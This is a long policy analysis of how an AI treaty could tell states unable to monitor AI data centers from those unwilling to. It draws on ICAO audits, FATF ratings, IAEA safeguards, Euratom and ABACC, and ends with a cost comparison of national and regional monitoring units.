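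Some governments lack the capacity even to report data. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to report. Rich governments can fail too, as when Iraq bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany for its secret nuclear program despite both countries' export controls.

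If Chayes and Chayes are right, the ministry probably didn't know about the 20,000 chips, read the definition of a data center differently, or was still waiting for parliament to pass a law. Expert help, a clearer definition or another year should then be enough to get the site listed, and a penalty would do little.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments generally comply with treaties, but think this is because most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces.

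Demanding treaties give governments more reason to cheat. In one model, two countries with 100% tariffs agree to cut them, and each can gain by breaking the agreement. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to end it forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

They also describe cases in which capacity wasn't the main problem. Rich countries that broke fishing agreements could have monitored their fleets if they had thought it was in their interest. From 1954 to 1978, oil tankers largely ignored a limit on discharges at sea. A new agreement then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect.

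If Downs and colleagues are right about the missing site, the government gained something by leaving it out, such as investment from an owner who wanted secrecy. Training its officials wouldn't change that, but a large enough penalty might:

chance of discovery × penalty > gain from hiding the site

If hiding the site is worth $50 million and other governments have a 25% chance of finding it, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter hiding it. If they have an 80% chance, the penalty only has to exceed $62.5 million, so better monitoring makes milder penalties workable.

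Each theory probably fits some duties better than others. Few governments would gain much by hiding an ordinary data center from a register, so inability plausibly explains most gaps in the register. A limit on training runs is more demanding, and a state that wanted to break it would have a strong reason to hide a large site. Capacity also doesn't explain compliance with every treaty. Among parties to the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, countries with more political capacity didn't comply better than others.

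### How the UN aviation agency scores governments

Inspectors can measure some of a government's capacity before anything goes missing. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, has audited governments' oversight of air safety since 1999. Its auditors use a standard list of questions (790 in the 2020 edition). A state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, with evidence.

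Each question belongs to one of eight elements of oversight. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives the average scores of 159 states.

| Element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Authorities with staff and funding | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
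| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The world average across all eight reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO, and the weakest elements were still resolving problems, qualified staff and surveillance. Over the decade, governments have become much better at training staff but hardly better at making companies fix what inspectors find. The gap between laws and resolving problems is widest in western and central Africa, where states averaged 83% for their laws in 2024, above the world average, but 36% for resolving problems.

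A low score can be temporary. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023, drew up plans to correct its failings, and reached 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. ICAO compared each state's latest audit with its previous one and found that the score had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15.

Old scores are therefore a poor guide. In a table that ICAO (2026) published in August, South Korea's 98% for airport oversight was based on a 2008 audit, and Malaysia's 48% on a 2020 review. ICAO had scheduled a new audit of South Korea for December 2026, and *USOAP Insight* (2026) mentions a time limit on old results as an option. States can also ask to postpone a visit, as seven did in 2025, including Canada. A postponement by itself is thus weak evidence that a government is hiding something.

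### Laws and results at the Financial Action Task Force

ICAO's overall score mixes questions about laws with questions about practice. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, rates the two separately. ICNL's *Procedures for the FATF Fourth Round of AML/CFT Mutual Evaluations* (2018) describes one rating for whether a country has the necessary laws and institutions and another for whether they work.

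According to FATF, 76% of countries had satisfactory anti-money-laundering laws by 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but CoinGeek reports that the figure for effectiveness was only 21%. FATF found that many countries had trouble prosecuting large cross-border cases and keeping criminals from using anonymous shell companies. An authority trying to find out who owns a shipment of AI chips would face much the same problem with shell companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a similar gap appears earlier, when countries pass the necessary laws. Nearly every member has named an authority, but about a third still lack part of the basic law.

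FinIntegrity (2026) explains that poor ratings feed directly into FATF's decisions about which countries to put on its "grey list" and "black list." Countries on the grey list have to follow a plan under closer monitoring, and FATF can call for countermeasures against those on the black list. Slaughter and May's *Financial Crime* reports that the newest round of evaluations will take place every six years instead of every ten, and that countries will automatically face "enhanced measures" if they haven't fixed their failings within three years.

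### A capacity test for AI monitoring

An AI treaty could copy ICAO's standard questions and FATF's separate ratings, and add exercises whose answers the testers already know. No treaty body has tried such a test for AI, so the measures and numbers here are only a proposal.

| Area | Law or procedure | Result to measure | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every site above the threshold must register | Share of independently found sites on the register; days from grid connection to registration | Testers give the authority 30 addresses, and it has 30 days to identify the reportable data centers |
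| Chip accounting | Owners must report serial numbers, sales and exports | Share of sampled servers in the declared place; share of imported chips with a known owner | An operator agrees to declare 40 servers that it doesn't have |
| Audit skill | Developers must describe their large training runs | Share of audits finished on time; share of conclusions that a second team confirms | Staff receive the records of a run that used three times the declared computation |
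| Legal access | Inspectors may enter sites and demand records | Days needed to obtain logs from abroad; share of requests that companies obey | Testers name a site, and inspectors have 48 hours to enter it and obtain its list of large customers |

The planted errors would test the whole office, including its follow-up. Suppose the treaty body arranges with several operators to put one error into each of ten of the 40 returns that the authority receives that year. One return might give power in the wrong unit, another might leave out a customer that rents 5,000 chips, and a third might list servers that also appear in a neighboring country's account. The authority would have 60 days to notice each error, question the operator and establish the correct figure. Noticing an error should earn little credit by itself, because governments score poorly at resolving the problems that ICAO finds.

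Filing a false return is normally an offense, so the law would have to allow test returns. The treaty body would keep a sealed list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone used the national totals. Only a few people could know about the exercise, because a friendly operator might warn the ministry.

Testers should also count false alarms, because an authority that challenged all 40 returns would catch all ten errors without showing any skill. One that challenged 12 returns and caught eight of the errors would have done much better. But ten errors is a small sample. An authority that normally catches only half of such errors would still catch eight or more about 5% of the time. Repeating the exercise over several years would give a more reliable result.

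The treaty body should publish a separate score for each area, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an authority knows of 90% of sites, can get into 80% of those, and notices 50% of the violations at the sites it enters. Its average is 73%, but the share of violations it would find is much lower:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%

Even that is optimistic, since violations are more likely at sites the authority doesn't know about. The treaty body should probably keep details of the missed errors confidential, because a smuggler could use them to avoid detection.

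### Signs of inability and of unwillingness

A low score shows that an authority performs badly, but not whether its government is unable or unwilling to improve it. Other governments can look for three kinds of evidence to tell which.

One way to tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to monitor its data centers is to offer help. A ministry that wants to find them but can't should usually accept. An offer to inspect a particular site is a better test than an offer of training, which a government could accept for years without changing anything. But a government may have innocent reasons to refuse an inspection, such as military secrets in the same building.

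It also matters whose sites the authority misses. Suppose a country has 40 data centers, ten of which belong to a company with close ties to the president. The authority has missed six sites, five of them the company's. If it had missed sites at random, the chance of at least five belonging to the company would be about 0.2%. That is a strong reason to investigate, but the authority may have missed the company's sites because they are newer, more remote or harder to classify than the others. Investigators should compare them with similar sites with other owners.

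The third kind of evidence is how the government performs comparable tasks. A state that collects sales tax from thousands of companies can identify owners, demand records and punish those who refuse. If it says it can't learn who owns 40 large buildings, it is probably unwilling rather than unable. Tax collection is weaker evidence about auditing training runs, because a good tax inspector may not know how to read a scheduler log. A government's ICAO scores could provide another comparison, if they are recent.

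Comparing a site's potential revenue with the cost of oversight also helps distinguish inability from unwillingness. At $2 per chip-hour, the 20,000 chips at the missing site could earn about $350 million a year, while the authority in the earlier budget example costs $5.4 million. If a country hosts such a site but leaves its authority without engineers year after year, its inability to monitor is in effect a choice.

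### One missing site, read two ways

The facts about the missing site might look like this.

| Fact | If the government is unable | If it is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Customs collected $60 million in tax on the servers | Customs never told the ministry | The government had the record and ignored it |
| The owner is the president's cousin | A few families own most large businesses | The ministry is protecting him |
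| The authority has five staff and no engineer | It couldn't have recognized an AI site | The government keeps it weak on purpose |
| The ministry has asked for a training course | It wants to improve | It wants to buy time |

Each fact is consistent with both inability and unwillingness, so the treaty body needs new evidence. It could offer to send a team to the site within 30 days, at its own expense, with officials from customs and the electricity company.

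Suppose that in 100 cases like this one, the government is unable in 80 and unwilling in 20, and that 90% of unable governments and 30% of unwilling ones would accept the offer. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how much a government's answer should change the estimate. Eight unable governments and 14 unwilling ones would refuse, so a refusal would raise the chance of unwillingness from 20% to 64%. Six of the 78 governments that accepted would be unwilling, so an acceptance would lower it to 8%.

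What happens next may show whether the government was unable or unwilling to monitor the site. If it was unable, the team might enter within a week and find that the importer had described the machines as office equipment. The ministry would then add the site to its register, customs would start sending it declarations for large server shipments, and the next new data center would appear on the list without outside help. If it was unwilling, the government might accept the visit, but the owner would close the hall for repairs until day 29. The team would then find empty racks and no logs, and the official who invited it would have changed jobs.

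Both explanations can also be true at once. The ministry may want to list the site while the president's office prevents it. Outsiders would then want to strengthen the ministry and pressure the president. A general sanction could instead weaken the ministry, the one office that was trying to comply.

### False excuses and misplaced penalties

If other governments always forgive incapacity, an unwilling government has an incentive to claim it. Chayes and Chayes recognize this risk and describe ambiguity, incapacity and delay as "defenses," like those in a courtroom, that a state can use only in good faith. They also give an example of what may happen when nobody objects. A treaty required certain Soviet radars to stand on the edge of the country, but the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 km from the border, and the United States didn't react. Some observers thought this lack of reaction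 contributed to the Soviet decision to build a later radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the border.

A state that reported a gap itself could therefore get help and a deadline, after which it could no longer plead incapacity. FATF's three years would be too long for AI chips, because the world's AI computing capacity would grow about 36-fold in that time at its recent rate. One year might be enough to list large sites, but developing audit skills would take longer.

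The opposite mistake is to punish a government that needs help. Cutting off its chip supply could drive away the companies whose fees would pay for its authority. It would also give other governments a reason to hide their gaps, since one that reported a missing site would suffer more than one that kept quiet. Sanctions also work best against poor and weak countries, and only major powers can impose them alone. Downs and colleagues note that Chayes and Chayes consider such penalties deeply suspect for that reason.

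Governments can avoid part of this dilemma by acting against the site before judging whether the state was unable or unwilling to monitor it. Exporters could refuse to sell chips, spare parts or repairs to an undeclared data center and its owner until inspectors had seen it. They wouldn't have to prove intent, just as a port can detain a tanker that lacks the right certificate without proving what its owner intended. A host government that had merely overlooked the site could end the restriction by letting inspectors in. The measure would be much weaker against a site that already had all the chips it needed, or in a country that made its own.

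## Training, aid and shared monitoring

If the treaty body concludes that a government wants to find its data centers but can't, other countries could train its staff, pay for equipment, lend it experts, or set up a joint body to do part of the work.

| Remedy | What it can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Skills for officials already in the job, and contacts abroad | Salaries that keep them there; legal powers |
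| Equipment | Register software, cameras, seals, power meters | People to maintain it and interpret the results |
| Lent experts | Scarce skills within weeks | A permanent staff; a right to enter buildings |
| Joint body | Inspectors, laboratories and software that a small state couldn't afford | Police and courts; records that no law requires |

Governments have tried all four in nuclear safeguards, the checks meant to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons.

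### The nuclear accounts that states keep

A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear activities, must set up its own system for accounting for nuclear material. The operator of a reactor or fuel plant records what arrives, leaves and remains. The national authority collects these records and uses them to report changes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), normally within 30 days of the end of the month. Inspectors then compare the reports with the operator's books and with the material itself.

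The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. The agency still relies on states' own accounts to know what it should find at each site.

A country with very little nuclear material, perhaps a few university samples and no reactor, can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of these duties. The original text, from the 1970s, didn't require even a first inventory and generally kept inspectors out. The IAEA's board rewrote it in 2005. Under the new text, a country must report what it has, tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and accept inspections.

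The board couldn't impose the new text on countries that had signed the old one. *Understanding States' Experience in Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) describes a long effort to persuade them to amend or cancel their protocols. Six countries did so in 2024, but 15 still had the old version 19 years after the board replaced it. Saudi Arabia kept it while building its first research reactor and gave it up only at the end of 2024.

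An AI treaty could also have lighter rules for countries with few chips. These countries should probably still have to make an initial declaration, give early notice of large projects and accept inspections, three duties that the IAEA had to add later. Notice could be due when a company applies for a large power connection. The full rules should apply automatically once a country passes a set number of chips. Otherwise the treaty body might spend decades asking governments to give up an exemption they no longer qualify for.

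### What COMPASS has achieved

The IAEA launched COMPASS, its most ambitious support program for national authorities, in September 2020. Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan took part in the pilot phase, which ended in March 2023. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined for 2024–2026.

COMPASS begins with a visit by experts, who look for weaknesses in six areas, including the law, the accounts, export controls and staffing. The government and the IAEA agree on a work plan, and the IAEA then pairs the country with up to three partner states with relevant experience. The program can combine training, equipment and lent experts, which are three of the four remedies.

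The IAEA's *Progress brief* says that the pilot led to new laws, regulations or procedures across the seven countries. A Malaysian nuclear official quoted in the IAEA's *COMPASS* calls the program "a game changer." In two years, it helped Malaysia review its regulations, write technical guidelines and license conditions, and improve its training. Malaysia would need to do almost all of the same things to monitor AI data centers. But the praise comes from a participant and appears on the organizer's website, and new procedures don't prove that a country's accounts became more accurate.

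The second group started slowly. The IAEA counts 16 activities in 2024, but eight of these were launch events and bilateral meetings. The other eight were all for Bangladesh and Ghana, and only two were in-person training, including a mock inspection at Bangladesh's Rooppur nuclear plant. Bangladesh had an advantage because experts had assessed its needs in 2022. Bolivia's assessment visit wasn't complete until March 2025, 14 months into a three-year program. An AI treaty body could avoid some of this delay by assessing countries before the treaty takes effect.

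COMPASS also depends on voluntary funding. When the IAEA published its brief, nine countries had contributed to the current cycle, and 18 countries and the European Commission had joined as partners. The agency reviews progress every quarter but was still only planning a long-term evaluation. The OPCW's help with chemical weapons laws has a similar weakness.

The program is also small, having taken on 11 countries in a little over six years. If 60 governments needed this kind of help with an AI treaty, reaching them all would take more than 30 years at that pace. More money would speed it up, but qualified experts are also scarce.

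### Lending experts and looking after equipment

Donor governments can lend experts to the inspecting body as well as to the country that needs help. Britain's support for the IAEA in 2021–2024 included three experts at no cost to the agency, along with inspector training and money for COMPASS (UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021 2024*). For an AI authority with no engineers, a lent specialist who could read scheduler logs would probably be the fastest help available. But the specialist would eventually go home, and would see confidential records while on another government's payroll.

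Nuclear experience also suggests that buying monitoring equipment is easier than running it. A European Commission unit develops, installs and maintains the devices that Euratom, the EU's nuclear safeguards system, uses across the EU. The unit has around 50 people, who also handle policy and training, according to the Commission's *Vacancy notice ENER/COM/2026/1294* (2026). The advertised job involves installing and repairing cameras and helping to interpret their recordings. A donor that gave power sensors for two large data halls to an AI authority would need to fund that kind of work for as long as the sensors were in use.

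Trainees also need somewhere to practice. The IAEA describes an Austrian nuclear power plant that never operated and is now used for training. An AI treaty body could rent a small hall and equip it with some retired chips, so that trainees could open racks and look for missing servers without interrupting a customer's work.

### Two joint nuclear inspectorates

Euratom shows how much authority governments can hand over. The European Commission runs its nuclear safeguards system on behalf of all the member states, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023). Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), inspectors "at all times have access to all places and data and to all persons" who work with nuclear material, as far as safeguards require. The Commission consults a country before an inspector's first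 assignment there and doesn't need to consult it again for that inspector's later visits.

The Commission can warn companies that break the rules, withdraw their financial aid, put them under outside administration for up to four months, or take away their nuclear material. The system excludes material for defense needs.

Euratom's inspectorate dates from 1960, when it covered about 140 installations besides mines. It later grew to cover around 700, plus more than 1,500 small holders of nuclear material. A joint body of that size can develop a tool once and use it at all the sites it inspects. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* (2026) describes software that leaves inspectors with 98% fewer camera events to review by hand. The center, the European Commission's own research service, says the tool still finds everything that matters.

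Joint rules can be slow to change. The European Commission (2025) proposed new safeguards rules in December 2023 to replace a regulation from 2005, and they took effect in July 2025, a pace that would be too slow for rules on AI chips.

A country that leaves a joint body also has to take over the work that body did for it. When Britain left Euratom, it needed its own safeguards authority. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now has that role, and its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes how it regulates British operators and supports IAEA inspections. Britain could give the work to an experienced nuclear regulator, but a small state that had sent all its AI monitoring to a regional office might have no one at home able to do it.

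Argentina and Brazil chose a much smaller arrangement. After decades of rivalry, they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. Inspectors from each country check the other's sites, which gives each government direct evidence about its neighbor from people with little reason to excuse what they find.

ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a secretariat of 12, half from each country, with 11 support staff. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries rather than full-time for ABACC, which calls them in for particular missions. It had 100 inspectors on its list in 2024 and used 55 of them.

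| ABACC in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| of which unannounced | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check a facility's design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days of work | 156 | 387 | 543 |

At 180 working days a year, 543 inspector-days is the work of about three full-time people. ABACC needs a much longer list of inspectors because the work comes in bursts and requires different skills. In 2024, for example, the transfer of used fuel at one Brazilian power plant required inspectors almost continuously from April to September. ABACC carried out 119 inspections in 2025 and had 98 inspectors on its list.

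Training these inspectors can be quick because they already understand nuclear plants. In October 2026, ten new Argentine inspectors took a five-day general course. A similar course could probably teach a data-center engineer to conduct an inspection, but it couldn't teach an ordinary customs officer to judge an AI training log.

Two friendly neighbors that inspect each other might agree to overlook violations. ABACC reduces that risk by inspecting jointly with the IAEA, under a four-party agreement described by NTI, a nonprofit working on nuclear and other global threats. Malaysia and Singapore could do the same by inspecting each other's AI data centers alongside a treaty body. Each has reason to care what happens across the border, though operators in Johor might see the Singaporean engineers as competitors.

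### Aviation inspectors for small states

A country with three airliners needs inspectors who understand engines, flight operations and maintenance, but can't keep them all busy. Many small states therefore share inspectors through regional safety oversight organizations. Some only advise, some lend inspectors, and a few issue certificates themselves.

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office serves ten island states, including Tonga, Samoa and Vanuatu, and its inspectors travel among them. Six Caribbean states share a single regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has about 800 staff and certifies aircraft designs for the whole EU. Industry fees pay for much of its work.

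These organizations clearly give small states access to inspectors they couldn't employ alone. It is harder to show that they improve oversight. Countries with weak authorities have the most reason to join, so simply comparing members with nonmembers would be misleading.

The record in western and central Africa is discouraging. Several countries there have belonged to regional aviation safety bodies for more than a decade, yet the region still scores far worse for resolving safety problems than for its aviation laws. Regional experts can help draft a regulation or find a fault, but the national government usually has to ground the airline.

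States that share a regulator also share the consequences of its failures. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration lowered its safety rating for the Eastern Caribbean authority, which affected all six states. As in shipping, each state remains responsible for safety even when it delegates the inspections. Without such a rule in an AI treaty, a government could blame the regional office for any data center it missed.

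### What governments already share on AI

The network of government AI institutes is the closest thing to a joint technical body. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

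Its members have run joint tests of AI models. One in 2025 compared safety results in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu, and another tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The tests didn't measure how much compute developers used or where the chips were, but they have given institutes practice in agreeing on methods and comparing results, which joint audits would also require. Each government pays for its own institute. At the launch, governments and other funders pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, not on monitoring.

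The United Nations has a wider membership, but its efforts so far are mostly plans. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose subjects include capacity building, in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. His term ends on December 31, 2026, so a successor will have to raise most of the money.

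The UN fund would help poorer countries get chips but not monitor them. African plans have a similar emphasis. The 55-member African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and the Africa Declaration on AI, signed in Kigali in 2025, proposed a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, companies and skills. In Southeast Asia, leaders of the regional bloc ASEAN agreed in October 2025 to create an AI safety network for research and shared guidance. ASEAN members Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia all face the new American chip rule, so the network would be a natural place to discuss a common register, although its founders did not give it that task.

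Development funds could support monitoring at little extra cost. A donor that pays for a public computing center could require the recipient to record each chip's serial number, keep utilization logs and let inspectors from a neighboring country count a sample of the chips. The recipient's officials would then learn monitoring on machines their own government controls. Recipients might reasonably object if donors didn't accept the same checks at home.

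### Four proposals for shared monitoring

No proposal for joint AI monitoring is close to adoption. The funding arrangements in the table are possibilities based on how similar bodies work.

| Proposal | Who might pay | Who would see secrets | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency | Members, through dues like the IAEA's | Agency inspectors, inside the largest data centers | Espionage; rules that rivals wrote |
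| Central chip register | Chip buyers, through a small fee | Register staff, who would know who owns how many chips | Rivals could infer its military or commercial plans |
| Satellite and open-source unit | Members, according to income | Few people, if it used commercial images and public records | Exposure of military sites |
| Pool of inspectors | Home governments for salaries, the treaty body for travel | Engineers from other countries | A competitor's engineer in the data hall |

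*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that would grow in stages. The government institutes would first test models, harmonize their methods, agree on international safeguards and begin checking compliance. The agency would try data-center inspections only after that. It would also help members share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. This might attract countries with nothing to inspect.

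Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters. Inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring, without looking at the model. The risk of exposing companies' secrets is a serious concern. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing theirs.

To persuade countries to join, exporters would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to any that didn't meet the agency's standards. The agency would need a support program and a grace period for governments that were trying to comply but lacked engineers. Belfield expects that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the restriction, and that the agency would more likely consist of American allies. That would leave China outside the system with about a tenth of the world's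 AI compute. Belfield also points out that the IAEA took 13 years to get a model agreement on inspections.

A chip register could start sooner. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A fee of 0.1% on a $31,000 chip would raise $31 million per million chips. A small host state would gain a lot from the register, because it could learn which chips were on their way before they reached its port. But reports from these six companies wouldn't cover resales or Huawei-designed chips, so the register would soon need reports from many more companies.

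The register's contents would also be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a country's computing capacity or the location of its chips could reveal strategic information. Each government could see full entries for its own territory and only totals for others. Inspectors could see more when they had a specific question. For the most sensitive work, the board mentions neutral data centers that rival countries would build and guard together.

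A unit that analyzes satellite images and open-source information would probably be the easiest to set up, since it could work without anyone's permission. Epoch AI already does similar work, and the EU has a shared satellite center in Spain that analyzes images for its members. But when France proposed an international satellite agency to monitor arms agreements in 1978, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the best satellites and little wish to share that advantage, opposed it. Commercial satellite images have since weakened that objection.

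A pool of inspectors could follow ABACC's model. Engineers would keep their jobs at universities, public computing centers or regulators, take a short course and be available for a few weeks a year. Host governments would probably insist on a right to reject individuals, as they can with IAEA inspectors. They can abuse that right, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Euratom's rule, which requires only a single consultation with the host government, offers better protection against such abuse, but few governments outside a close union would accept it.

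### Ten small states and one regional unit

Suppose ten neighboring countries have 40 reportable data centers among them. Two of these, in different countries, are AI-scale sites with 10,000 H100s each. In the earlier example, a national authority with the same workload cost $5.4 million a year.

If each country sets up its own unit, we assume it hires two scarce specialists, so that one can check the other's work, and four other staff. Specialists cost $350,000 a year each and other staff $100,000. Each unit also spends $300,000 on offices and software, and $100,000 on audits, outside experts and travel.

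Alternatively, the countries could share a regional unit with the same staffing as the national authority described earlier. Each country would keep a two-person office with a $50,000 budget to issue legal orders and escort inspectors. Secure links, translation and extra travel would add $600,000.

| Yearly cost | Ten national units | One regional unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce specialists | $7.0 million (20 people) | $2.1 million (6 people) |
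| Other staff | $4.0 million (40 people) | $3.4 million (34 people, 20 of them in national offices) |
| Offices, software, storage | $3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Audits, outside experts, ordinary travel, clearance | $1.0 million | $0.9 million |
| Secure links, translation, extra travel | None | $0.6 million |
| Total | $15.0 million | $8.5 million |
| Average per country | $1.5 million | $0.85 million |

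The regional unit saves 43%, but more importantly, it needs only six specialists, whom the ten countries might find. The national plan needs 20, who would be very hard to recruit. Sixteen of them would also work in countries without an AI-scale site, where they would have few large training runs to audit and good reason to leave.

The result depends on how much each country wants to do alone. If each national unit had one specialist, the units would cost $11.5 million in total. Without specialists, they would cost $8 million, slightly less than the regional plan, but nobody in the ten countries could audit a training run.

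The governments would also have to agree on who pays. If they split the bill equally, a country with two ordinary data centers would pay as much as one hosting 10,000 AI chips. A yearly fee of $300 on each of the 20,000 chips would raise $6 million, enough to run the regional unit and its links, and each government would then pay only $250,000 for its own office. But all the fee income would come from two sites, so the unit would lose half its budget if one operator moved its chips elsewhere.

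Members could also leave. If the unit's own costs stayed the same, sharing it among five members would still be slightly cheaper than running separate national units, but sharing it among four would not. The founding agreement should therefore require a departing country to give perhaps two years' notice and keep paying during that time. The country would also need copies of its own records and enough time to train people to use them.
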